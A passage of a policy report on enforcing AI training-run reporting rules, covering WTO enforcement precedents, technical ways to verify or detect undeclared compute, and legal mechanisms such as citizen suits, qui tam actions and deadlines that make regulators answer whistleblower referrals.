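The World Trade Organization (WTO) once had one of the strongest enforcement systems of any international body. A panel rules on a complaint, either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, and the members then adopt the result. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. Adoption and permission both go through unless every member objects, including the winner, so the state that broke the rules can't stop the penalty, as with snapback.

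In the dispute over American subsidies to Boeing, WTO members adopted an appeal ruling in April 2019 that the United States was still not complying, and arbitrators then set the level of retaliation, according to the Council of the European Union. The EU imposed its countermeasures, then suspended them for five years in July 2021, when the two sides agreed a truce. The United States had won a similar case over Airbus and had its own tariffs in place, so European pressure was only one reason for the deal.

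Appointing appeal judges, however, requires the agreement of every member. The United States objected to how the Appellate Body worked and blocked all new appointments, so since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. Members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can stop the case by appealing to a body that cannot sit. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void", and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) says it gives the loser a "de facto veto power". The drafters made the penalty automatic but not the appointment of the judges who had to act first. A similar gap left the restored UN sanctions on Iran without monitors.

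One response is to agree on a substitute in advance. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* recounts that in April 2020, 19 WTO members announced an interim arrangement, usually called the MPIA, in which they promised to take appeals among themselves to arbitrators for as long as the Appellate Body can't function. The arbitrators' decisions are binding, and the WTO's usual enforcement procedures apply to them.

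It matters that governments agree to arbitrate appeals before they know which cases they will lose. The law firm Freshfields describes how Qatar proposed arbitration to Saudi Arabia after a panel had already ruled in their dispute. Saudi Arabia refused and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case, and the dispute ended only with a political settlement in January 2021. China has joined the interim arbitration arrangement, though the United States has not. The second award under the arrangement, which Aceris Law discusses, concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights, so at least one great power has let the arbitrators rule on its conduct.

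The EU also prepared a penalty for states that stay outside. Its own law had allowed trade countermeasures only after a dispute had passed through every stage at the WTO, including the appeal. The European Commission (2021) explains that a country could now escape a binding ruling simply by appealing. Regulation 2021/167, in effect since 13 February 2021, lets the EU act once three things have happened:

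1. A panel has ruled at least partly in the EU's favour.
2. The other side has appealed to the Appellate Body, which can't hear the case.
3. The other side has not agreed to interim arbitration.

Stewart (2021) objects in *The amended European Union enforcement regulation* that the EU can retaliate whenever it believes it has won some part of a case. This is a fair worry, because the EU may now act on a panel ruling that appeal judges would once have overturned. Völkerrechtsblog's *The EU's 'My Way or the Highway' Approach?* describes the regulation as a way to press other countries into the interim arrangement. That seems accurate, but it also means a country can avoid the countermeasures by accepting an independent appeal, as it would have had to before 2019.

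The first serious test was a dispute over Indonesia's restrictions on nickel ore exports. A panel ruled for the EU, and Indonesia appealed into the void. In July 2023 the Commission asked businesses for their views on using the regulation, with a deadline of 11 August, according to *A WTO DS Workaround for Appeals Into the Void* (2023). It also continued to invite Indonesia to join the interim arrangement. No countermeasures are publicly known to have followed. The EU and Indonesia concluded talks on a wider trade agreement in September 2025, but it is unclear whether the threat helped. A small country that won a similar case could hardly copy the EU, because tariffs hurt only when the country imposing them buys a lot from the target.

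### Which features went with compliance?

Penalties seem to depend most on whether others can withhold a benefit from the state. The ICC could easily establish that Mongolia and Hungary had failed to arrest a visitor it wanted, and neither state could block the finding, but the court had no benefit to withhold from them. Members of the chemical weapons organisation could outvote Syria and its allies to suspend Syria's voting rights, but those rights meant little to a government fighting for survival. CITES and the FATF, by contrast, can affect trade and investment that a country's businesses want.

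A simple test helps but isn't essential. FATF assessments are long and open to argument, yet its list still affects where money flows. Under CITES's mechanical rule, a state has little to dispute and knows exactly how to end its suspension. The violator must not be able to block the decision. At the WTO, the right to retaliate had been a serious threat, but it became almost useless once the losing side could stop a case by appealing.

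Five cases can't prove any of this. The bodies differ in far more than these three features, above all in how much they ask. Filing a trade report takes a government a few weeks of clerical work, while a government that arrests a visiting president could lose its main supplier of fuel. CITES might get good results with a weak penalty just because compliance is easy. The cases are also known because somebody started a proceeding, so they leave out states that obeyed because they feared a penalty. This may make all of these bodies look less effective than they are.

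The six CITES rounds are better evidence than the comparison between bodies, because the duty and the penalty stayed the same throughout. They support the modest claim that a state that can easily report will often do so when it otherwise faces a known loss in 60 days. Notifying a regulator of a training run takes about as little effort as filing a trade report, so the claim could also hold for developers that have merely neglected to report. The rounds are much weaker evidence about a developer that is hiding a run, because its main burden would be disclosing the run at all.

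Most of the states that these bodies penalised were also small or poor. The United States faced a penalty in only one of these cases, the Boeing dispute, and it reached a truce with the EU while it was keeping the Appellate Body empty.

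## How could an unreported or under-reported training run be proved?

To prove under-reporting, a regulator must show that the developer's declared compute figure is too low, whereas somebody has to find an unreported run before anyone can prove it. Some laws already entitle regulators to see documents that they can use to begin checking a declared figure. Finding an undeclared run is much harder, and governments have built few tools for either task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 technical mechanisms and found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them.

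### Checking a declared figure

The usual estimate of training compute starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Another estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of one chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips actually reach. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models. They give the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of these chips perform:

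10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

They reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

Erben and colleagues would make every developer report both estimates and would treat a gap of more than tenfold between them as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ twofold. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The gap would exceed tenfold only if the true figure were above 9 × 10^25. A threefold gap would give the regulator good reason to demand the chip logs and data counts behind each estimate, but the regulator would need those records to prove a breach.

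Electricity provides a third estimate, because the EU's documentation rules cover the energy a model consumed. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements. Over 29 days that comes to about 7 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If the developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP also reported 20 GWh for training on H100s, an official could calculate:

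(20 ÷ 7) × 10^25 ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This assumes 40 percent utilisation. At 20 percent the result would still be 1.4 × 10^25, so if all the electricity went into the run, it very probably crossed the threshold.

All three estimates rely on information from the developer, and they will agree if the developer has falsified all of it consistently. The regulator therefore needs a record that someone else keeps. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record how many chips each customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, so a bill for 20 million would be hard to reconcile with the declared figure. But the bill only sets an upper limit on the size of the training run, since the customer may have spent some of those hours on experiments or running finished models. Ansari considers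 these records usable now and cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to mislead it.

Billing records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. It is also unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand them from a cloud company. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud company for the records and submit them as proof of compliance.

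### Testing what the chips did

A stronger check is to repeat part of the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work between rival states. A data centre operator logs everything its chips do. A verifier then reruns samples of that work in a separate data centre that both sides trust, and checks whether the results match the log.

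A successful rerun proves that the declared work took place, but the chips may have done other work too. The operator therefore also has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, the operator must account for all but 6.9 million of them:

(21.6 − 6.9) ÷ 21.6 ≈ 68 percent

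Over a full year the share rises to 92 percent, because the site has more hours in which to fit a run.

The main obstacle is secrecy, because the verifier needs the developer's code, and perhaps its model weights, inside a data centre that neither side has secretly compromised. Scher and Thiergart think such a data centre could take years of joint work to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes preserving evidence in the meantime with a device that records a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If the verifier later asks, the operator must show that its declared work matches those fingerprints.

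Another option is a meter on the site's power supply. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which takes less power, so consumption rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. The meter detected at least 96 percent of runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Operators could hide some runs, but in small-scale training the only method that worked raised the compute needed by 93 to 267 percent.

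Ansari complained in April that no study gave false-alarm rates for power monitoring. The simulation begins to fill that gap, but nobody has yet confirmed the result at a real data centre. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

Sensors closer to the chips can do better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short intervals that contained prohibited training. This method needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work for comparison. If the recording is incomplete, the monitor raises constant alarms, which at least shows that something is wrong, but if it is corrupt, the monitor can miss training with no sign of a fault.

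### Finding a run that nobody declared

The checks above work only for a known developer or site. To find unknown cloud customers, a government could adopt a know-your-customer rule, which makes cloud companies identify anyone renting large amounts of computing power. The companies would also have to ask who owns the customer and what the work is for, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The repealed Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models. Ansari describes a proposal for each company to count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at half the EU threshold would come after about 3.5 million H100-hours.

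Such a rule doesn't cover developers that own their chips. A customer can also divide its work among several companies or countries, so each sees only part of it. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) for an international reporting system that would combine what each one sees. To protect customers, it would collect only general usage data where possible. He accepts that national security may require exceptions, but these could cover the runs other governments most want to know about.

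A register of chips would cover owners as well as renters. Owners would tell an authority which AI chips they hold and where, and update the entry after a sale. Inspectors would then visit and count a sample. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips and governments could track new chips from there. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to track.

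Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, to show how much outsiders already know about those chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China in general, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Its catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the chips, partly because it focuses on large, visible sites. A government with more sources could therefore locate more chips.

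### What can a satellite see?

Satellite images can be taken without anyone's consent, but they show the building, not the chips inside. The best clue to what it contains is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they can use cooling equipment that is common on other buildings. The times in the table assume 40 percent utilisation.

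| H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same on a larger scale | 3 days | 29 days |

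Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A training run at a site just under 10 MW could therefore pass the EU's compute threshold in about a month without satellites detecting the site. The run would need about ten months to pass California's threshold, which gives employees and electricity companies more time to notice it. Newer chips that do more computation with the same power would shorten both periods.

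The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with smaller sites. The result also holds only if nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be hard to hide.

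Hidden buildings matter less for today's leading companies. Erben and colleagues note that xAI already had 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis in July 2024, and companies often announce such projects. It is harder to determine what the chips are doing, because photographs can't show that.

Electricity records can help inspectors find possible sites because data centres draw a lot of power day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and some cryptocurrency mines and factories have a similar pattern of use. Inspectors would still have to visit many innocent sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that they might even check aluminium smelters in case someone has converted one. It also points out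 that electricity data is usually less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments could share it more easily.

Whistleblowers can link a building and its chips to a particular model, which these methods cannot do. A large run needs many skilled workers, and any of them might come forward. A single account may be mistaken or malicious, but an engineer can tell investigators which logs to request.

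A released model's test results may also point to unreported compute. More training compute generally improves performance, so Erben and colleagues would investigate a model that does unusually well for its declared compute. Better data or methods could also explain such a result, so it would not prove on its own that compute went unreported.

### Six layers or one chain?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely separate layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. In their view, each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, so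 the system would still work if one failed.

In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, each step depends on the one before. Inspectors first locate the AI chips, then set aside those that could not support a large run, and finally check what the rest are doing. If they miss a large group of chips at the start, the later checks can't make up for it. But much of the scheme can work with simple tools. Where the technology isn't ready, governments can let inspectors count chips, install cameras and watch the entrances.

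Both groups agree that most of the technical methods need years of development. If governments needed proof next year, they would have to rely on physical access and people. A government that accepts inspectors can settle most questions by letting them count, but if it refuses, investigators would be left with whistleblowers, intelligence and satellites. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach, which would be much easier to prove than a hidden run.

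The next table combines the assessments of these two groups with those of Ansari, Erben and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | A declared figure is implausible | Now | The developer's |
| Cloud billing records | An upper limit on a customer's compute | Now, but legal access is uncertain | The cloud company's, often abroad |
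| Know-your-customer rule | Who rents enough chips | Near term | Cloud companies' in several countries |
| Chip register and inspections | Where declared chips are | Now, with political support | The host state's |
| Satellite images | A large site exists | Now, above about 10 MW | Nobody's |
| Whistleblowers | Potentially any part of a breach | Now | An insider's |
| Power meter at the site | A known site is probably training | Tested in simulation | The operator's |
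| Rerunning declared work | The declared work took place | Needs a trusted data centre | Both sides' |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much compute each chip performed | Needs new or adapted hardware | Chipmakers' and host states' |

Counting operations on the chip would come closest to measuring what the thresholds regulate. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this feature, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. A regulator that starts a case in the next few years should not rely on having it.

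### When does one run end and the next begin?

All these methods measure work done by chips, whereas the EU's threshold applies to the total compute behind a model. The two figures match well when a developer does all of a model's training in one run on one cluster, but less well when it keeps updating the model for years or adds a lot of training after the main run.

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another later trains it further with 3 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but neither company's billing records show a run that large. Erben and colleagues would count both amounts. To prove the total, an official would also have to show that the second company started from the first company's model, which can't be inferred from chip-hours.

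Merged models cause a similar problem. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the total of 10^26. They admit that this could undercount and that regulators may have to change the rule if developers exploit it. Until an authority settles such questions, a developer can accept every measurement and still deny that it crossed the threshold.

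Hardware records don't show which model a computation was for, so Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular training techniques from the computation total. A simple rule that counts all training of a model is easier to check, even if it includes some computation that adds little to what the model can do.

### Does the compute figure matter?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor way to identify dangerous models because smaller models often outperform larger ones, and good data and better methods can matter as much as scale. She also argued that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 operations has a clear scientific basis as a threshold, and that any fixed number soon becomes outdated.

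Erben and colleagues accept much of this but reply that compute is still the best available indicator before a model exists, when nobody can test its abilities. They would use it only to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and would review the threshold regularly. This answer is fairly convincing for the EU, where the Commission can also designate smaller models, but less so for the American state acts, which define a frontier developer by compute.

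Hooker's criticism also affects what regulators can prove. Scher and Thiergart, who call pre-training compute a "highly imperfect proxy for risk", cite an estimate that developers need about three times less compute each year to reach the same performance. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25, which a 10 MW site could supply in about a month. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up, more of the runs they need to find will fit in buildings that satellites miss. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a verification system. If regulators keep the current threshold, they can still prove breaches, but developers won't have to report some capable models.

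An official who receives a referral may also object that proving a developer used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP without telling anyone establishes a breach of the reporting duty but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A prosecutor with limited staff could reasonably prioritize a case in which someone was hurt.

### What if the recipient still does nothing?

Better evidence helps when the recipient of a referral hesitates because it doubts the facts, but it does little when a veto is likely, as in the Syrian case, or when an attorney general has decided not to sue.

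Other people can act on the evidence if they can see it and check it. California's attorney general acted after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and investors act when a country is added to the gray list. Another regulator could open its own case over a training run, and a chip seller or cloud company could refuse further business.

The most convincing evidence is often the hardest to publish. Billing records contain a customer's secrets, leaked documents may identify the whistleblower, and intelligence agencies protect their sources. Satellite images, building permits, company announcements and test results of released models are easier to share, but they usually show only that a developer could have carried out a large run. An investigator can still publish the calculation used to estimate the run's compute, with assumptions such as the number of chips and the range of utilisation,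 so that others can repeat it.

Digital fingerprints could help show whether an operator had altered its confidential records. If an independent body had held the fingerprints since training, any later change to the records would create a mismatch. A court or foreign regulator that obtained the records could then check them, even if the first authority had never opened the file.

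## How can an authority be made to answer a referral, or be replaced if it does not?

Someone who sends a referral and hears nothing can ask a court to make the authority act, but courts in the United States and the EU rarely agree. Some laws instead let a different agency or a private person pursue the case. None of the four AI laws compared earlier does this for a missed notice of a training run.

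### Why American courts rarely order enforcement

In the leading American case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to intervene because it had never approved the drugs for executions. The FDA refused. An appeals court found the refusal irrational, but all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the agency.

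Eight justices held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. They reasoned that an agency has to judge whether someone broke the law, whether it would win and whether its staff have more urgent work, and that it knows more about these questions than a judge does. A refusal to act also does not take away anyone's liberty or property. The justices compared such a refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

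The presumption does not hold where Congress has told the agency when to act. The justices' example was a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and, if the Secretary finds probable cause of a violation, "shall" sue. The word "shall" is not enough by itself. The food and drug act said violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but the justices read this as the ordinary language of criminal statutes, which doesn't require anyone to prosecute every case.

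The majority in *Heckler v. Chaney* left open whether courts could review a refusal based only on the agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction, or a general policy so extreme that the agency has abdicated its responsibilities. Justice Brennan added refusals to enforce a valid regulation, refusals that violate constitutional rights and refusals bought with a bribe. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, also saw several legitimate grounds for review. But these exceptions are hard to use. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a case in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request for enforcement. The appeals court found no standard in the statute or the regulations for judging the refusal, and it rejected the claim of abdication.

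*Heckler* applies to federal agencies, so it doesn't bind a state court considering New York's or California's attorney general. State prosecutors usually have similar freedom, though, and under the AI acts they "may" sue. A legislature that wanted a different result could copy the labour law and require the attorney general to investigate every referral, and to sue on finding probable cause that a developer failed to send a required notice. Such a rule suits missing notices better than most breaches because a court can easily check whether the developer sent a notice, though the parties could still argue about whether the run crossed the threshold.

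Requiring an explanation would be less intrusive. Justice Marshall agreed with the result in *Heckler* but not with the presumption. He pointed out that federal agencies must already explain briefly why they deny certain written requests, and that this rule may have applied to the FDA. He would have let courts review refusals but defer to the agency in most cases. More pressing problems would usually be a good enough reason for an agency to refuse.

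### Can anyone sue the Commission for silence?

The EU has a procedure for this, which Article 265 of its main treaty lays down (in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012)):

1. The complainant calls on the Commission to act.
2. The Commission has two months to define its position.
3. If it doesn't, the complainant has two more months to bring the case to the EU's courts.

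Member states and other EU institutions can use the procedure without showing a personal interest. A private person can use it only to complain that the Commission failed to address a binding act to them. This is a serious obstacle for a whistleblower or researcher, because the Commission would address a designation or a fine to the developer.

The Commission's discretion is a further obstacle. In BAILII's *Case T-126/95*, the company Dumez sued the Commission for failing to act, and the court declared the action inadmissible because the Commission was free to decide whether to open infringement proceedings against a member state. An individual therefore had no right to demand that it take a particular position. The AI Act also uses "may" for designations and fines, so a court would probably reason the same way.

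*Dumez* also explains that a failure to act means failing to take a decision or define a position. Someone who receives a different decision from the one they wanted can't use this procedure, so the Commission can defeat the action with a letter of refusal. Challenging the refusal requires a separate action, and a private person must normally show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them if the Commission did not address it to them.

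Even a powerful complainant may wait years for a ruling on an authority's failure to act. The European Parliament sued the Commission on 4 March 2021 for not suspending visa-free travel for Americans. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Parliament in *Case C‑137/21* (2023) on 5 September 2023, 30 months later. A developer could finish ten consecutive 90-day training runs in that time.

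### Citizen suits after 60 days' notice

Citizens can enforce some American environmental laws directly. Under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, a citizen sends notice of a violation to the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If neither government is diligently pursuing the polluter in court after 60 days, the citizen can sue. The court can order the polluter to comply and pay a penalty to the Treasury. It can also make the polluter pay the citizen's legal costs, which lets groups with little money bring cases.

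Environmental groups began to use this right widely in the early 1980s, when federal enforcement declined. After groups gave notice that they would sue Laidlaw, a company that discharged too much mercury into a South Carolina river, the company tried to avoid their suit by asking the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The federal trial court ruled that this was not diligent prosecution, let the groups continue and later imposed a penalty of $405,800.

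The groups in that case could rely on Laidlaw's own figures, because the act makes polluters report their discharges and the reports are public. Nobody publishes figures for an undeclared training run, so a citizen would need an insider or some of the evidence described in the previous section.

American federal courts also require standing, which means the plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The Laidlaw plaintiffs had standing because local people had stopped swimming and fishing in the river. Standing is harder to establish for a missing report, as *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* showed in 1998. The Steel Company had failed for years to file required reports on hazardous chemicals. After an environmental group sent notice, the company promptly filed all the overdue reports. The EPA took no action, so the group sued over the past delays.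 The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the reports had arrived and any penalty would go to the Treasury, which would not remedy the group's injury.

The group lost in court, but its notice had produced the missing reports, so the result is better for a reporting duty than the loss suggests. The same incentive works badly, however, on a developer that wants to hide a run, because the developer can wait to see whether anyone notices and then file without a penalty.

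Secrecy makes it even harder for members of the public to establish standing to sue. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue over a political organisation's undisclosed finances because the law would have made the information public and they could have used it when voting. A training-run notice goes to a regulator in confidence, so the public wouldn't have seen it even if it had been filed.

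These limits apply only in federal courts. California already lets private parties sue in the public interest to enforce Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals, after giving 60 days' notice. They don't have to show that the chemical harmed them, and they keep a quarter of any civil penalty. The state could add a similar right to SB 53.

### Continuing a case that the government declines

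The False Claims Act punishes people who cheat the federal government out of money. It lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf in a *qui tam* action. The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret. According to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the seal lasts at least 60 days, and the defendant doesn't receive the complaint until the court gives permission. The government uses this time to study the evidence and decide whether to take over the case, and it often asks the court for more time.

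If the government declines to take over the case, the relator (the private person who filed it) may continue alone. A defendant found liable may owe three times the government's loss. *Qui Tam*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, puts the relator's share of the recovery at no more than 30 percent when the government has declined. Only the first person to file can bring a given claim, and nobody can base one on information that is already public unless they were its original source.

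The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* show how much money these cases have produced.

| Settlements and judgments | All *qui tam* cases | Cases the government declined | Declined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1986 to September 2025 | $60.97 billion | $7.86 billion | 13% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | $2.63 billion | $0.31 billion | 12% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | $5.34 billion | $2.29 billion | 43% |

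The figure for 2025 is misleading. It includes a $1.64 billion judgment against Janssen, a drug company, in a case the government had not joined, as the National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026) explains. Janssen appealed, and according to TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the government has not yet collected anything. Without this case the declined share would be about 18 percent:

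(2.29 − 1.64) ÷ (5.34 − 1.64) ≈ 0.18

The payments to relators support the same conclusion. The department pays them out of money it has collected, and in 2025 relators in declined cases received only $44 million, about 2 percent of the headline sum, compared with 29 percent in 2022. Still, $7.86 billion over 39 years is a lot of money from cases officials chose not to pursue. The statistics don't include how many declined cases failed, so they can't show whether relators usually choose well.

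The cases can also take years. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it had misrepresented patients' conditions to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The government declined to join, and she litigated alone for five more years, according to the National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026). In 2024 the trial court dismissed her case without deciding whether there had been fraud. It held that relators exercise so much government power that they must be properly appointed as officers, and she had not been.

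An appeals court reversed this on 1 September 2026. It reasoned that a relator doesn't hold a government office because her role is temporary, personal and limited to one case. But it sent back to the trial court two other questions about whether Congress can let private people do work that the Constitution gives to the president. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in such arguments and that several appeals judges share their doubts. Every appeals court to rule has upheld private suits, though Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that the others last considered the question more than 20 years ago.

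A new federal law on training runs would face the same uncertainty, but a state law would not, because these arguments concern the president's powers. In either case, legislators would have to create a new right, since a developer that fails to report a run has not normally taken government money.

They would also have to decide how much to pay. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty is $300,000, which is little for an engineer who may lose a well-paid career and spend years in court. Thirty percent of the 600 million euro fine in the earlier EU example would be 180 million euros, which would attract good lawyers but probably also some weak claims.

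### Three months of silence under data protection law

Under the EU's data protection regulation, a complainant can take a national authority to court if it doesn't handle the complaint, or if it goes three months without telling the complainant about the complaint's progress or outcome.

Going to court has sometimes produced decisions. The privacy group noyb complained about Spotify in January 2019, then sued in Sweden because the authority had not decided the case. The court sided with noyb, relying on Swedish rules about delay, and the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor in June 2023. That was more than four years after the complaint, a poor result when the right to go to court starts after three months. An authority can also satisfy the three-month rule by sending a progress report. A complainant cannot insist on a fine either, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an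 authority that finds a breach need not always impose a corrective measure.

The regulation also lets other authorities intervene. When a company operates across borders, one national authority normally leads, and Ireland's leads for Meta. In urgent cases another authority can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask a board of all the authorities for a binding decision. Norway, which applies the regulation although it isn't in the EU, used this power in July 2023 to ban Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising without a valid legal basis. It later fined Meta a million kroner a day. In late October the board ordered Ireland to extend the ban across Europe.

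Hamburg's authority made a similar request in 2021, after forbidding Facebook to use data from WhatsApp, but the board did not consider the matter urgent enough and only asked Ireland's authority to investigate. An authority can therefore overcome another's delay, but only if it persuades most of the other authorities.

### A missed notice, day by day

These devices could be combined in a single procedure. In the earlier example, a 90-day run is above the EU threshold and a notice is due by day 7 of training. Here the notice doesn't arrive, and on day 14 an engineer sends chip logs showing the size of the run to the authority. The deadlines in the table are illustrative, and the last column shows how close current laws come to this procedure.

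| Day | Step | Current AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The engineer makes the referral | The EU has an anonymous whistleblower tool |
| 17 | The authority acknowledges it and checks that it contains evidence | The EU tool lets the engineer follow the case; the acts set no deadline |
| 44 | The authority must open a case or refuse with reasons | No such deadline |
| 45 | If it has done neither, a public register lists the referral as overdue, without names | California will publish only a yearly summary of incidents |
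| 51 | The file goes to another enforcer, which has 30 days | Illinois sends incident reports to two offices, but only one can seek the main penalties |
| 81 | The engineer may sue | No private right to seek the penalty |
| 90 | Training ends | |

The last step comes 67 days after the referral, so the engineer would have to report by day 23 to be able to sue before training ends. Longer deadlines would soon make this impossible. The Clean Water Act's 60-day period would run out on day 74, even without another enforcer. Waiting through three months of silence, as in data protection law, would take until about day 105, when the model might already be on sale.

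A court wouldn't decide the case in the nine days between day 81 and day 90. It might order the developer to preserve its records, but the earlier steps matter more. A developer that knows the file will reach another enforcer on day 51 has a reason to send its notice before then, as the Steel Company did with its overdue reports. The law should keep a penalty for late notices to discourage developers from waiting to be caught.

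An authority could introduce some of this without new legislation. The Commission could promise to acknowledge referrals, answer within 30 days and publish figures on overdue ones. The New York office that receives reports might do the same by regulation. But courts may not enforce such a promise. In *Heckler*, the prisoners relied on a policy statement in which the FDA called itself "obligated" to investigate certain uses of drugs, and the Supreme Court refused to hold the agency to it. A deadline that complainants could rely on in court would have to be in the statute.

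Transferring a referral to another enforcer or allowing private lawsuits would certainly need legislation. In the EU, the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so no national authority could take over a case. In the United States, the three state acts will overlap from January 2027, and New York's attorney general may be able to sue over an incident that California's ignored. But a state could not act on a missed notice until it had created a duty to send one. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes an independent body that could set and enforce binding rules. That body could serve as the other enforcer, but it could also ignore referrals unless its statute set a deadline.

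### Why an authority might need the freedom to say nothing

An agency with few staff cannot pursue most complaints. If every referral had a deadline, complainants rather than officials would decide what the agency worked on. The AI Office is already short of staff and may have more important work for them than answering referrals.

The cost depends mainly on what the agency has to do by the deadline. Suppose it receives 300 referrals a year, can dismiss or file each in half a working day, and investigates one in ten for 20 days:

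(300 × 0.5) + (30 × 20) = 750 working days

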